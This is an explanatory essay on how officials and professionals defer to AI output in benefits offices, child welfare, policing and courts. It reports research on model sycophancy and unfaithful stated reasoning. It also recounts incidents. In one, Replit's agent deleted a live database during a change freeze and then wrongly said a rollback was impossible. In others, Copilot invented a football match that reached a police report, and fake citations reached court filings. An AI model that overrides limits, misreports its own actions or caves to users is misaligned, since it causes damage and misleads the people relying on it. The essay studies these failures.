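*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a setting very close to the invented benefits office. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 received no advice. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers had fixed in advance how many suggestions were wrong, from none to 21.

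The control group averaged 49 per cent accuracy. Even the worst chatbots, which were right 53 to 73 per cent of the time, raised this by 8 percentage points, and the best raised it by 27. Gosciak and colleagues then took the 35 questions that had come with a wrong suggestion for at least some caseworkers and compared accuracy with wrong advice, no advice and right advice.

| Questions | Wrong advice | No advice | Right advice |
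|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 29.7% | 75.0% | 85.4% |
| Medium | 22.2% | 53.9% | 79.1% |
| Hard | 13.2% | 22.4% | 67.7% |
| All 35 | 18.5% | 38.0% | 72.9% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy most on easy questions, which three quarters of caseworkers would have answered correctly without advice. By the formula above, a chatbot would have to be right about 81 per cent of the time on easy questions before it raised average accuracy, but only about 17 per cent of the time on hard ones. The figure for easy questions is rough because it is based on only four questions. Even so, an office has reason to be wary of giving staff chatbot advice on matters they already handle well.

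The caseworkers also ignored much good advice. When every suggestion was right, they still answered only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and found that it began when the chatbot was about 80 per cent accurate, roughly the level of a real chatbot built for such caseworkers.

The same people relied on the chatbot both too much and too little, accepting many wrong suggestions and rejecting many right ones, because they couldn't tell which were which. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no connection with its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They reported following about 70 per cent of its suggestions, and how often they agreed with it didn't depend on how good it was.

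Caseworkers who saw the chatbot's suggestions took a median of 37 seconds per question, and those who didn't took 38, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that people defer to save time. Those with suggestions reported slightly less mental effort, but the difference could easily be due to chance. More likely, they deferred because they didn't feel sure enough of their own knowledge to overrule the chatbot.

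Gosciak and colleagues had asked participants not to look anything up, so the result isn't quite automation bias as aviation psychologists understood it, where the right information is within reach. At work, a caseworker could open the policy manual, though she might not. In the study, 37 per cent of participants failed a demanding attention check, and the researchers kept them in the main analysis because they thought such distraction was realistic.

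### Does an algorithm carry more weight than a human expert?

In three experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a person. Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half the participants read that a machine learning algorithm had produced the score, and half that consultants had. In both versions the score was supposedly 95 per cent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose whether to believe the score or the evaluations.

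The first experiment involved 605 Dutch citizens, who could plausibly make such a decision because volunteers sit on Dutch school boards. Only 11.5 per cent dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when the score came from an algorithm, compared with 11.9 per cent when it came from consultants. In the second experiment, with 904 citizens, the figures were 10.8 per cent for the algorithm and 9.5 per cent for the consultants. Neither difference is statistically significant. About four in five participants relied on the written evaluation instead.

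These results count against the idea that people treat algorithms as special authorities. They don't show how much a score influences the decision, because every participant was given one, but the influence was probably small. Across the two experiments, 11.1 per cent of those in the algorithm groups followed the score, not much more than the 9.0 per cent who dismissed the third teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation.

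The task also removed two of the usual reasons for deferring. The contrary evidence was in the next column of the table, so participants didn't need to search for it or divide their attention. The caseworker with the one-page summary would have to go through sixty pages to find contrary evidence.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

People may also follow advice mainly when it agrees with what they already believe, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call *selective adherence*. In their second experiment, they gave the lowest-scoring teacher a typical Dutch surname for some participants and the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, for others. They compared the decisions of 792 participants of Dutch descent.

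The participants dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher 12.3 per cent of the time when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6 per cent when she had a Dutch one. The researchers had registered this prediction beforehand. The difference is significant on a one-sided test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction (p = 0.042), but not on the more usual two-sided test (p = 0.083).

The result is weaker still for algorithms alone. The teacher's name made a difference of 6.7 percentage points when the score came from consultants, but only one point (11.6 against 10.6 per cent) when it came from an algorithm. The sample was too small to show that this gap between consultants and algorithms is real, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reasonably report one effect for both. But the experiment provides little evidence that people follow *algorithms* selectively.

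Research on American courts is consistent with their theory. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Megan Stevenson's study of Kentucky, which made risk scores mandatory in pre-trial decisions in 2011. Judges were more likely to override a low score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one. In experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, lay participants followed a risk score more when it was high for a black defendant or low for a white one. The Kentucky evidence comes from real decisions, but the judges knew things about defendants that the records don't contain, which may explain part of the difference.

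### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

After Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had planned their third experiment, with civil servants as participants, a political crisis broke out over the Dutch tax authorities' use of a learning algorithm. The algorithm flagged childcare benefit applications that seemed likely to be fraudulent, partly on the basis of nationality. Officials then reviewed the flagged applications by hand and could ask the families for more information. They wrongly accused large numbers of families of fraud, mostly families with dual nationality, and demanded repayments of up to tens of thousands of euros. Some families went bankrupt, and others broke up under the strain. A parliamentary report titled "Unprecedented Injustice" came out in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

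The officials' checks did not correct the algorithm's bias. The Dutch data protection authority found both the automated selection and the individual investigations discriminatory. This fits selective adherence, since officials apparently accepted the algorithm's flags when these pointed to families they already tended to suspect. The case doesn't prove this explanation, because officials may have trusted every flag equally while the algorithm singled out minorities.

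The experiment went ahead in February 2021 with 1,345 civil servants. This time participants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants. When the scores came from the algorithm, 4.8 per cent dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher, compared with 8.6 per cent when they came from the consultants. Participants were also less likely to dismiss the lowest-scoring teacher if she had a Moroccan name (5.0 per cent) than if she had a Dutch one (8.3 per cent), the reverse of what the citizens had done.

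Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal is the most plausible explanation. A third of participants mentioned it when the researchers asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between algorithm and consultants was smaller (6.9 against 8.8 per cent) and not statistically significant, though only a large gap would be detectable in a group of that size.

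The civil servants may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially as the invitation came through a panel with links to the government. Nobody ran the experiment on civil servants before the scandal, so there is no way to tell how they would have answered in 2019. The experiment also doesn't show how long such caution lasts.

### Risk scores and case notes in child welfare

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied how officials use a score in real cases, which a survey can't show. They analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided whether to investigate 207 reports of suspected maltreatment. For some of these reports, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from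 home within two years. The caseworkers were supposed to discuss the report before looking at the score.

Eiermann and colleagues found that when a score agreed with the caseworkers' view, the caseworkers said it sounded about right and went on to the next report. The researchers found no instance of a caseworker questioning such a score. The caseworkers considered mid-range scores useless. When a score contradicted their view, they looked for reasons it was wrong, such as giving too much weight to old allegations. The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision, and in both a high score led the team to take a report more seriously.

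Some of the caseworkers' objections were sound. The tool used only historical records, not the new report, so a team that had just read about an injured child had good reason to overrule a low score. Scores that agreed with the team had the same weakness, but nobody raised it in those cases. Although an agreeing score doesn't change a decision by itself, it can do harm if a team that has made a mistake takes it as confirmation and stops discussing the case. These findings come from one county, soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were filming them.

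Language models may be more useful to such teams, because they can work with the notes themselves. Moon, Tamura and colleagues tried this with a large Canadian child welfare agency in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (CHI 2026). They had the language model Llama 3.1 read about 6,000 notes from 100 cases and mark which ones were relevant to the goals in each family's plan, then compared its labels with their own.

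The model did worse on longer cases. It agreed with the researchers on 80 per cent of notes in short cases and about 73 per cent in the two longest groups. It wrongly marked 27 per cent of irrelevant notes as relevant in short cases, 47 per cent in long ones and 38 per cent in the longest. It missed 13 to 15 per cent of relevant notes at every case length. In one type of miss, it failed to connect a hospital's acronym and the name of a legal form with a mother's mental health treatment, a connection a caseworker would have recognised at once.

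Moon and colleagues didn't test whether caseworkers would accept these mistakes. But the model was less accurate on long cases, and if people defer more when checking is laborious, caseworkers would be most tempted to defer on those cases.

The study also shows a limit of using accuracy to measure deference. One plan called for the parents to work with a mediator, but the caseworker had reluctantly ended up mediating between them herself. The agency's own experts could argue either way about whether notes on this were relevant to the plan. When professionals can't agree on the right answer, researchers can record that a caseworker followed the model, but they can't establish that following it was a mistake.

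### Algorithm aversion

People show *algorithm aversion* when they reject advice from an algorithm that they would have accepted from a person. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation". Their lay participants gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, although experienced forecasters gave it less.

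Rejecting good automated advice shows aversion to algorithms only if people would have been more likely to accept the same advice from a person. The Los Angeles caseworkers rejected many correct suggestions, but they might have rejected the same suggestions from a colleague. Of the studies of officials described here, only the third Dutch experiment found a preference for human over automated advice in a direct comparison. That preference may have been reasonable, because the experiment took place a month after the Dutch government resigned over a discriminatory algorithm.

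The conflicting results make more sense given what people had already seen or heard of the system. Dietvorst's participants had watched the algorithm fail, and the Dutch civil servants had read about a failure in the news. Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that pilots and doctors, who work with reliable automation every day, defer more than their participants did for that reason, and that officials may defer more as they get used to AI. If so, people would be least watchful when a system is nearly always right.

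Expertise helps when it allows people to recognise a wrong answer. The most experienced radiologists were the best at resisting bad suggestions, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often. Years in the job alone help less. Among the Los Angeles caseworkers, who had to cover many programmes besides food assistance, experience was only weakly related to accuracy.

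Forming a view before seeing the advice also seems to help, though not reliably. The Colorado teams discussed each report and agreed on a decision before they looked at the score, and they hardly ever changed their minds. The dermatology physicians also committed to an answer first, but they gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA wrongly contradicted. Unlike the Colorado teams, who saw only a number, the physicians were answering examination questions alone and saw an answer with sources.

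The same caseworker could therefore overrule one AI output and defer to another. If a fraud score contradicts what she knows about a claimant, she can easily find reasons to doubt it. But when she reads an AI assistant's summary of a file she hasn't opened, she has no view of her own to check it against.

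## What does it mean when an AI system admits a mistake or explains itself?

Suppose the caseworker vaguely remembers a call from the claimant and types, "I think she phoned us about her March earnings." The assistant tells the caseworker she is right, apologises for the oversight, and changes the line to "The claimant reported her March income by telephone." It may have done this without checking the call log, finding the entry or learning anything, though the caseworker may well assume it did all three.

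### What an apology involves between people

When a colleague says "Sorry, I missed that call", she is talking about a note she had vouched for. Her apology implies that she now sees what was wrong with it and gives others reason to expect that she will read the call log next time. If she misses calls every week, they stop taking much notice of her apologies.

*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve components of an effective apology. In its example, a café server looking at a phone spills coffee over a customer's book. Most of the components are things the server might say, such as admitting carelessness and offering to replace the book, but one requires action rather than words, which here means replacing the book and putting the phone away.

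Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots cannot apologise. On their account, someone who apologises reports a feeling but also takes responsibility for a wrong and commits to acting differently, so they must be able to make and keep such commitments. In one of their examples, a user complained to Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer a few days earlier had cost $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and understood how frustrating this was, then asked what the question had been about.

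Part of this argument assumes that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, which other philosophers dispute, but the point about conduct doesn't depend on that assumption. Chatbots also tend to apologise whether or not they have done anything wrong. In an example on the blog AI Weirdness, ChatGPT apologises for advising a start-up to hire a giraffe as its chief executive, although it had never given that advice.

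Some philosophers think users pretend that chatbots' assertions are real. Magnus and colleagues argue that this can be useful, because the pretended claim may lead the user to a fact about the world, but that if she pretends a chatbot has apologised, she learns only about an imaginary character. They allow that this could change if chatbots apologised more profusely for graver errors and refused to apologise when they had made none.

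### What happens when a user objects

The software adds the caseworker's objection to the conversation, and the model continues the whole text. An apology and a revised answer are likely continuations. The revised line about the telephone call may therefore come from her message rather than from the call log.

The caseworker's correction usually doesn't change the model. It may be lost when she closes the chat, and a colleague who asks for a summary of the same file may get the original line.

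Some products have a memory feature that carries information from earlier conversations into later ones. Magnus and colleagues point out that free versions often lack this, that people may switch it off for privacy, and that users may not know whether they have it. Memory can stop the caseworker from seeing the same error twice, but it can also preserve a mistaken correction, and it doesn't necessarily help her colleagues.

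A developer can change the model for everyone by retraining it, while a caseworker can only report an error to the supplier. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after users complained that it agreed with them too readily, and released a corrective update within weeks, as Jittham (2026) recounts in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*.

### How easily models give up a right answer

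Researchers call a model's tendency to side with the user *sycophancy*. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, measured it in eight recent models from eight developers. They asked each model 200 questions and then pushed a particular answer three times, more directly each time. When a question had a known answer, they always pushed a wrong one. The models answered without first doing the step-by-step reasoning that many of them can do.

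| What the user pushed | Model agreed at the end |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer about an easily checked fact | 1.3% |
| A wrong puzzle answer that one clue rules out | 6.4% |
| A wrong puzzle answer that takes 4 to 16 clues to rule out | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for something unknowable | 8.0% |
| One side of a disputed policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

The models mostly kept their answers when they could easily check the user's claim. On the harder puzzles, they gave in 3.5 per cent of the time on items they could reliably solve and 35.5 per cent on items they couldn't. A concession on a hard question therefore suggests that the model couldn't defend its own answer, but it doesn't show that the user's answer is better.

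The same may be true of files. If the caseworker insists that the claimant phoned on 3 April, the assistant can check that date in the log. If she insists only that the claimant phoned at some point, the assistant has to go through the whole log to refute her, and it may be more likely to agree.

More reasoning helped with the reasoning questions. When Yang and colleagues reran two of the models at their maximum reasoning setting, neither adopted a wrong answer to these questions. But one of them, GPT-5.6-Luna, still endorsed about nine in ten personal choices. An office can't count on reasoning to stop the assistant agreeing with staff who press it on a matter of judgement, such as whether a claimant deserves a second chance. The researchers used scripted conversations and left out the instructions an office's supplier would add, so rates in a deployed assistant may differ.

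Studies disagree about which kind of pressure is most likely to make a model accept a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues found that repeating the wrong answer was slightly more effective (15.0 per cent) than adding bad arguments (12.9) or emotional appeals (13.2). In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), repetition was the least effective method. A GPT model in that study gave up correct answers in 17 to 19 per cent of trials overall, but when the user appealed to authority, it did so in 39 per cent of trials on one set of questions and 48 per cent on another. The two studies used different models and questions, so either result may hold for a given assistant. A supervisor who mentions her rank might get more agreement from it than a trainee would.

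### Why agreement is weak evidence of error

When a model gives in, how much more likely is it that its first answer was wrong? That depends on how often it gives in when it is wrong and when it is right:

odds of error after it gives in = odds before × (rate of giving in when wrong ÷ rate of giving in when right)

If the two rates are equal, the concession is no evidence. Jittham's experiment allows a rough estimate of both rates for six older models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and a scripted user then contradicted every answer, so the user was right whenever the model had been wrong.

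On average, the models changed a right answer to a wrong one in 19.4 per cent of trials and a wrong answer to a right one in 6.1 per cent. About 60 per cent of their first answers were right, so they gave up roughly a third of their right answers and a sixth of their wrong ones. The ratio in the formula is therefore about a half, so a concession made it *less* likely that the first answer was wrong.

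However, the published figures imply that these changes lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points, while Jittham reports a fall of only 6.3. If the smaller fall is correct, the models gave in about a quarter of the time whether they had been right or wrong, and the ratio is close to one. With either figure, giving in did not indicate that a model had been wrong. People also find this task very hard, and models may do better on tasks where they can look something up.

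Asking the assistant to think again without suggesting an answer is a weak check. In Jittham's experiment, asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 per cent of answers. *Not One Belief* (2026), which tested short factual questions, found that such challenges turned correct answers into wrong ones, while neither challenging a wrong answer nor asking the question again corrected it.

### Confessions from Replit's agent and from Grok

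In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building a product with Replit, a coding service. Replit's AI agent, a system that carries out commands as well as writing text, deleted his live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then wrote that it had run unauthorised commands and panicked when queries came back empty. It called this "a catastrophic failure on my part".

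The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces. SFist (2025) reports that Replit later confirmed the database was back and attributed the agent's claim to hallucination. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

The confession contains several claims that need different evidence. Lemkin could confirm the deletion by looking at the database, and he could test the claim about recovery by trying a rollback. The claim that the agent panicked is harder to check and may only reflect how people usually explain such blunders. Investigators writing an incident report would use logs to establish which commands ran, when, and with whose permission, and would also ask why the agent could reach live data at all. Although the agent's account attributed the failure to the agent itself,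 Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and announced that the company was changing its system to separate development databases from production ones.

Readers can also mistake a generated apology for a company's statement. In January 2026 several newsrooms reported that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had apologised for generating a sexualised image of two young girls. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) explains that a user had asked Grok to write the apology, and that xAI itself had said nothing for days. The apology stated that xAI was reviewing the matter. According to *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, a Reuters headline began "Grok says", while the company answered press enquiries with an automatic reply dismissing the "legacy media". Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice*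 (2026) criticises the newsrooms for treating generated text as a corporate admission. The incident was real and serious, but the coverage could lead readers to believe that someone at xAI had accepted responsibility and promised to act.

### Does stated reasoning show what led to an answer?

Researchers call the reasoning a model writes before answering *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer. A common test is to ask a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer but its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out what changed the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that models often switched without mentioning the hint in experiments by Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and by Yanda Chen and others in 2025.

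*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a more exact definition. Whatever in the question affects the answer should do so by way of the written reasoning. This requires three things:

- The reasoning is enough to determine the answer.
- It includes everything in the question that bears on the answer.
- Altering the reasoning alters the answer.

If altering a model's written reasoning doesn't change its answer, the reasoning may be a justification for an answer the model would have given anyway. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work by Boppana and colleagues (2026) in which models kept writing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. It also cites 2025 evidence, from Emmons and colleagues among others, that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. The written steps of a long income calculation may therefore be a better guide to how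 the assistant reached its total than a short explanation is to why it wrote "did not report".

The caseworker may not see the reasoning that the assistant writes before answering. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how models' reasoning can diverge from the answers that follow, and *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a finding that the reasoning may be the more faithful of the two. If she later asks why the assistant wrote the line about March, it generates a new explanation, which may not match either its earlier reasoning or its answer.

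An explanation can still be useful when it isn't faithful. If the assistant cites a bank statement on page 31, she can open page 31 and check whether it supports the decision, however the model arrived at its answer. But the claimant's nationality may have influenced the answer even if the explanation never mentions it. To find out, the office would have to test the assistant on altered copies of the file, as it would to test understanding.

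### Do apologies from machines restore trust?

Most experiments on this question involve robots. In a typical one, a robot makes a mistake and then apologises, denies it, explains it or does nothing, and participants rate how much they trust the robot. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert combined 22 such studies, with 3,763 participants, in a meta-analysis that Hindi (2025) describes in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*. Apologies and explanations worked best, but attempts at repair overall had only a small effect compared with doing nothing, an effect Esterwood calls "so small that it's not practically meaningful". In their earlier work, reported by the World Economic Forum (2023), trust did not fully recover after three mistakes, whatever the robot said.

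In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), a robot's denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did, and people with a trusting disposition responded better to apologies. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* found compensation more effective than apology, denial, explanation or silence.

Chatbots may differ from robots because people deal with them mainly through language. *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) had people build LEGO cars with instructions from an assistant based on a language model. They trusted the assistant significantly more when it told them about its mistakes than when it did not try to repair trust, and telling them early tended to work better. Magnus and colleagues cite *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) as finding that people prefer chatbot apologies that include explanatory detail and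 express empathy.

These studies mostly measure whether trust goes up, which is only desirable if the system is reliable enough to justify it. If an assistant leaves out one phone call in twenty both before and after it apologises, an apology that raises the caseworker's trust makes her judgement worse. An early warning about a specific mistake is more useful, because she then knows what to check.

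Apologies may also fail to predict what a system does next. *From Apology to Action* (2026) studied language models playing a strategic game in which they could apologise to each other and pay compensation. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini, compensation often accompanied renewed cooperation. But across all the models, neither compensation nor cooperative language reliably accompanied better behaviour. The study covers games between models, not conversations with staff, but its method of ignoring the wording and recording what the system does afterwards would suit an office.

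### Corrections that a reader can check

A model's second answer can be better than its first, especially if the user has supplied new information. *Not One Belief* cites earlier research which found that models rarely improve their reasoning without outside feedback. A missing page from the call log counts as such feedback, but an expression of doubt such as "Are you sure?" does not. The revised answer is useful to the caseworker if it includes details she can check, such as the date of the call and the page that records it, rather than only acknowledging her objection.

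She can learn more by asking the assistant a neutral question, such as "Which calls from the claimant does the log record, and on what pages?" If she has already objected and it has agreed, she can open a new conversation and make the opposite objection. If it agrees again, its agreement gives her no evidence about the call.

If she finds the call in the log, the log entry is her evidence, and the apology adds nothing to it. She still has to correct the summary in the file and report the omission.

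## How does an unchecked AI output become an official statement?

If the caseworker never checks the line about March, it stays in the file, and the next reader may not know that an AI system wrote it. In a similar public case in October 2025, West Midlands Police gave football safety advisers in Birmingham a report that mentioned a match that never took place. The false reference came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can search the web.

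### The match that never took place

Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. Birmingham City Council was responsible for the safety certificate and took advice from a Safety Advisory Group that included police officers and councillors. The police first planned for away fans to attend, but changed their minds largely because of disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024.

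On 1 October an officer discussed Amsterdam with Dutch police commanders by video. Nobody recorded the meeting, and the officer threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. The chief inspector of constabulary, Sir Andy Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, found that the force's first oral briefing to the safety advisory group, on 7 October, was broadly accurate. On 9 October the group's chair asked for a clearer rationale for excluding away fans. The gold commander, the senior officer in charge of the operation, replied on 10 October with a letter that contained false statements about Amsterdam. Some of the letter's content came from an AI search, according to the Home Affairs Committee's inquiry report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). On 16 October, after another oral briefing, the group advised that Maccabi fans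 should get no tickets.

The invented match appeared only after that decision. The ban drew heavy criticism, including from the prime minister, and the group arranged to reconsider it on 24 October. The chair asked the police for written evidence that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The force stated in its report that Maccabi's last match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match had taken place. The ban stayed in place, and Villa played Maccabi without away fans.

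So the West Ham match cannot have caused the original ban, though it was part of the evidence for keeping it. The AI material in the earlier letter could have influenced the original ban, because the chair had received it six days before the decision. Cooke found that the briefing on 16 October did not repeat the letter's incorrect information, but he pointed out that the commanders would have had it in mind when they recommended the ban.

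The report contained many other errors:

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| 5,000 Dutch officers policed the Ajax match | Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan was thrown into a canal, apparently by a pro-Palestinian group |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official Dutch reports record one alleged assault on one driver |
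| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that Copilot had also supplied some of the main claims about Amsterdam, but it did not specify all of them. At least one error seems to have had a human source. Dutch commanders said they had mentioned 5,000 officers to the force, but about a different match, in Paris. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later described the figure as a "professional assumption".

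### What the chief constable told MPs

On 1 December 2025, MPs on the committee asked Guildford about the West Ham match. He said it came from "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used AI. On 6 January 2026, he told them that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. On 12 January, he wrote to correct this. In the part of his letter quoted by The JC, a Jewish newspaper, he said he had only just learned that the match came from Copilot.

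The committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it. Officers had used Copilot without authorisation and did not tell him at first. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee criticised Guildford for not finding out, because MPs had already asked him about AI once. Guildford had also told Cooke that the force had not used AI for the report, while another interviewee told Cooke that the match was "an AI hallucination".

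The denial reached Parliament in much the same way as the match had reached the advisory group. Guildford had a note on the subject and relied on advice from others in the force, and MPs then heard the denial from a chief constable. Nobody at the top knew where the match had come from, so people gave two plausible origins for it, both of which were wrong.

Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar* added a further mistake by stating that Cooke found Guildford had compiled inaccurate intelligence using AI. Cooke's letter contains no such finding. It attributes the search to the force and the report to the silver commander, the officer responsible for the operational plan. The article also reports that the Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, and that he announced his retirement two days later.

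In March 2026 the force's use of Copilot was still temporarily suspended, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026). Suspending the tool deals with one source of false statements, but it doesn't explain how a false statement got past so many people.

### How the source disappears

Whoever ran the search saw the West Ham match in an answer from Copilot. In the report, the match appeared in an ordinary sentence with a date and the name of a competition, and nothing distinguished it from what the Dutch police had said or what officers had read in official documents. Readers therefore couldn't tell which claims came from Copilot and treat them with more caution.

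The sentence also gained authority from the seniority of the officers involved. The silver commander prepared the report, and the most senior level of the force appears to have approved it. Cooke noted that the police had sent more representatives than usual to the group's meetings, and more senior ones. He concluded that the force had argued its case so emphatically that members had little option but to accept it.

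As in the benefits office, each reader could also assume that someone earlier had checked the report. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure, and an outsider would suppose that the report had gone through it. Cooke found that some of the material had not, and that the officer in charge of intelligence for the operation had not helped prepare the report. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that members of the group would not have wanted to second-guess the police, but thought they should have looked at the public record of events in Amsterdam.

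Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, had that public record in front of him. He told MPs that he was "satisfied" with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, though his inquiries were continuing. In the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate's report that contradicted that intelligence. He had earlier written that the advisory group, not the police, was accountable for the decision, but the group depended on the police for its facts.

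Adding more readers helps only if they check independently. Suppose four people handle a report, and each catches half of the errors when she checks. If all four check independently, one error in sixteen gets through. If the first checks nothing and each of the others trusts the person before her, every error gets through in a report that four people have approved.

Most of these readers did not know they were reading an automated output, so they were trusting a police force rather than showing automation bias. Training them to be wary of AI would have done little good unless someone had also told them which sentences came from it. The officer who ran the search could have done this by writing "Copilot search, not checked" beside the match. But an officer who isn't supposed to be using Copilot has a reason to leave out such a note, so banning the tool could make its outputs harder to trace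 if staff keep using it.

The errors probably also got through because they supported the ban the force had already decided to recommend. Most of the false claims about Amsterdam made Maccabi's fans look more dangerous than they had been, so officers had little reason to question them. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, had influenced the force's assessment, and the committee agreed.

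### Invented cases in court

Unlike the police report, legal arguments normally name their sources. When a language model invents a court judgment, it usually invents a citation for it too, so the reader sees a false source label.

The leading English decision on this is the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In one, Frederick Ayinde challenged a council's failure to house him while it reviewed its decision on his application. His barrister, Sarah Forey, wrote that the council had a duty to house him, although the statute says only that it "may". In support she cited *El Gendi v Camden*, a case that does not exist. The reference number she gave belongs to a real judgment about a charity's business rates, so a reader who checked only that the number existed would have found nothing wrong.

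Forey cited five fake cases in all, as the Associated Press reported in The Independent's *UK judge warns of risk to justice*. She denied using AI, and the judges said she had given no coherent explanation. In the other case, a £90 million claim involving Qatar National Bank, the solicitor relied on 18 non-existent cases that his client had found with AI tools. The judges called it "extraordinary" that he had depended on his client for legal research.

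The judges held that anyone who uses AI for legal research has a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before using them in their work. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it covers those who rely on a trainee's work or an internet search. A lawyer therefore can't defend a false citation by saying she assumed the colleague who gave it to her had checked it.

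A lawyer who files false citations will probably be referred to her regulator, as the lawyers in both cases were. She is in contempt of court only if she knew the material was false, or at least had no honest belief that it was true, so carelessness alone is not enough. The judges also expected heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to prevent such filings, and warned that courts would ask whether they had done so.

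Nine months later, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, admitted a similar failure in opposing appeals by two people who faced extradition to Romania. According to Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026), two non-existent cases first appeared in the CPS's grounds of opposition, and junior counsel then repeated them in another document. Nobody noticed them when the court considered whether to let the appeals proceed. The Law Gazette reports that they did not appear in the later skeleton argument, the written summary of a party's case.

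Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that the CPS told the judge that generative AI may have been the immediate source of the errors, but that the "operative cause" was a human failure to verify the citations. This is consistent with *Ayinde*, which holds lawyers responsible for errors, whatever produced them. The errors came to light before the hearing, and the judge said they had not affected his decision.

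The CPS had cited the invented cases to show, correctly, that courts still followed a 2008 House of Lords decision. In the High Court's *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*, the judge agreed that the decision was still binding and relied on real cases to show it. A housing lawyer might have spotted the mistaken account of the law that Forey's invented case supported. The CPS's account was correct, so an expert reader had less reason to look up the cases cited for it.

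Even exposing an invented case can help it spread. Judges often quote fake cases in full to show what went wrong. The law firm Kingsley Napley quotes Matthew Lee, a barrister who tracks such incidents, warning that this puts the false material into official judgments. Someone who later finds the passage through a search, without the judge's comments around it, may mistake it for law.

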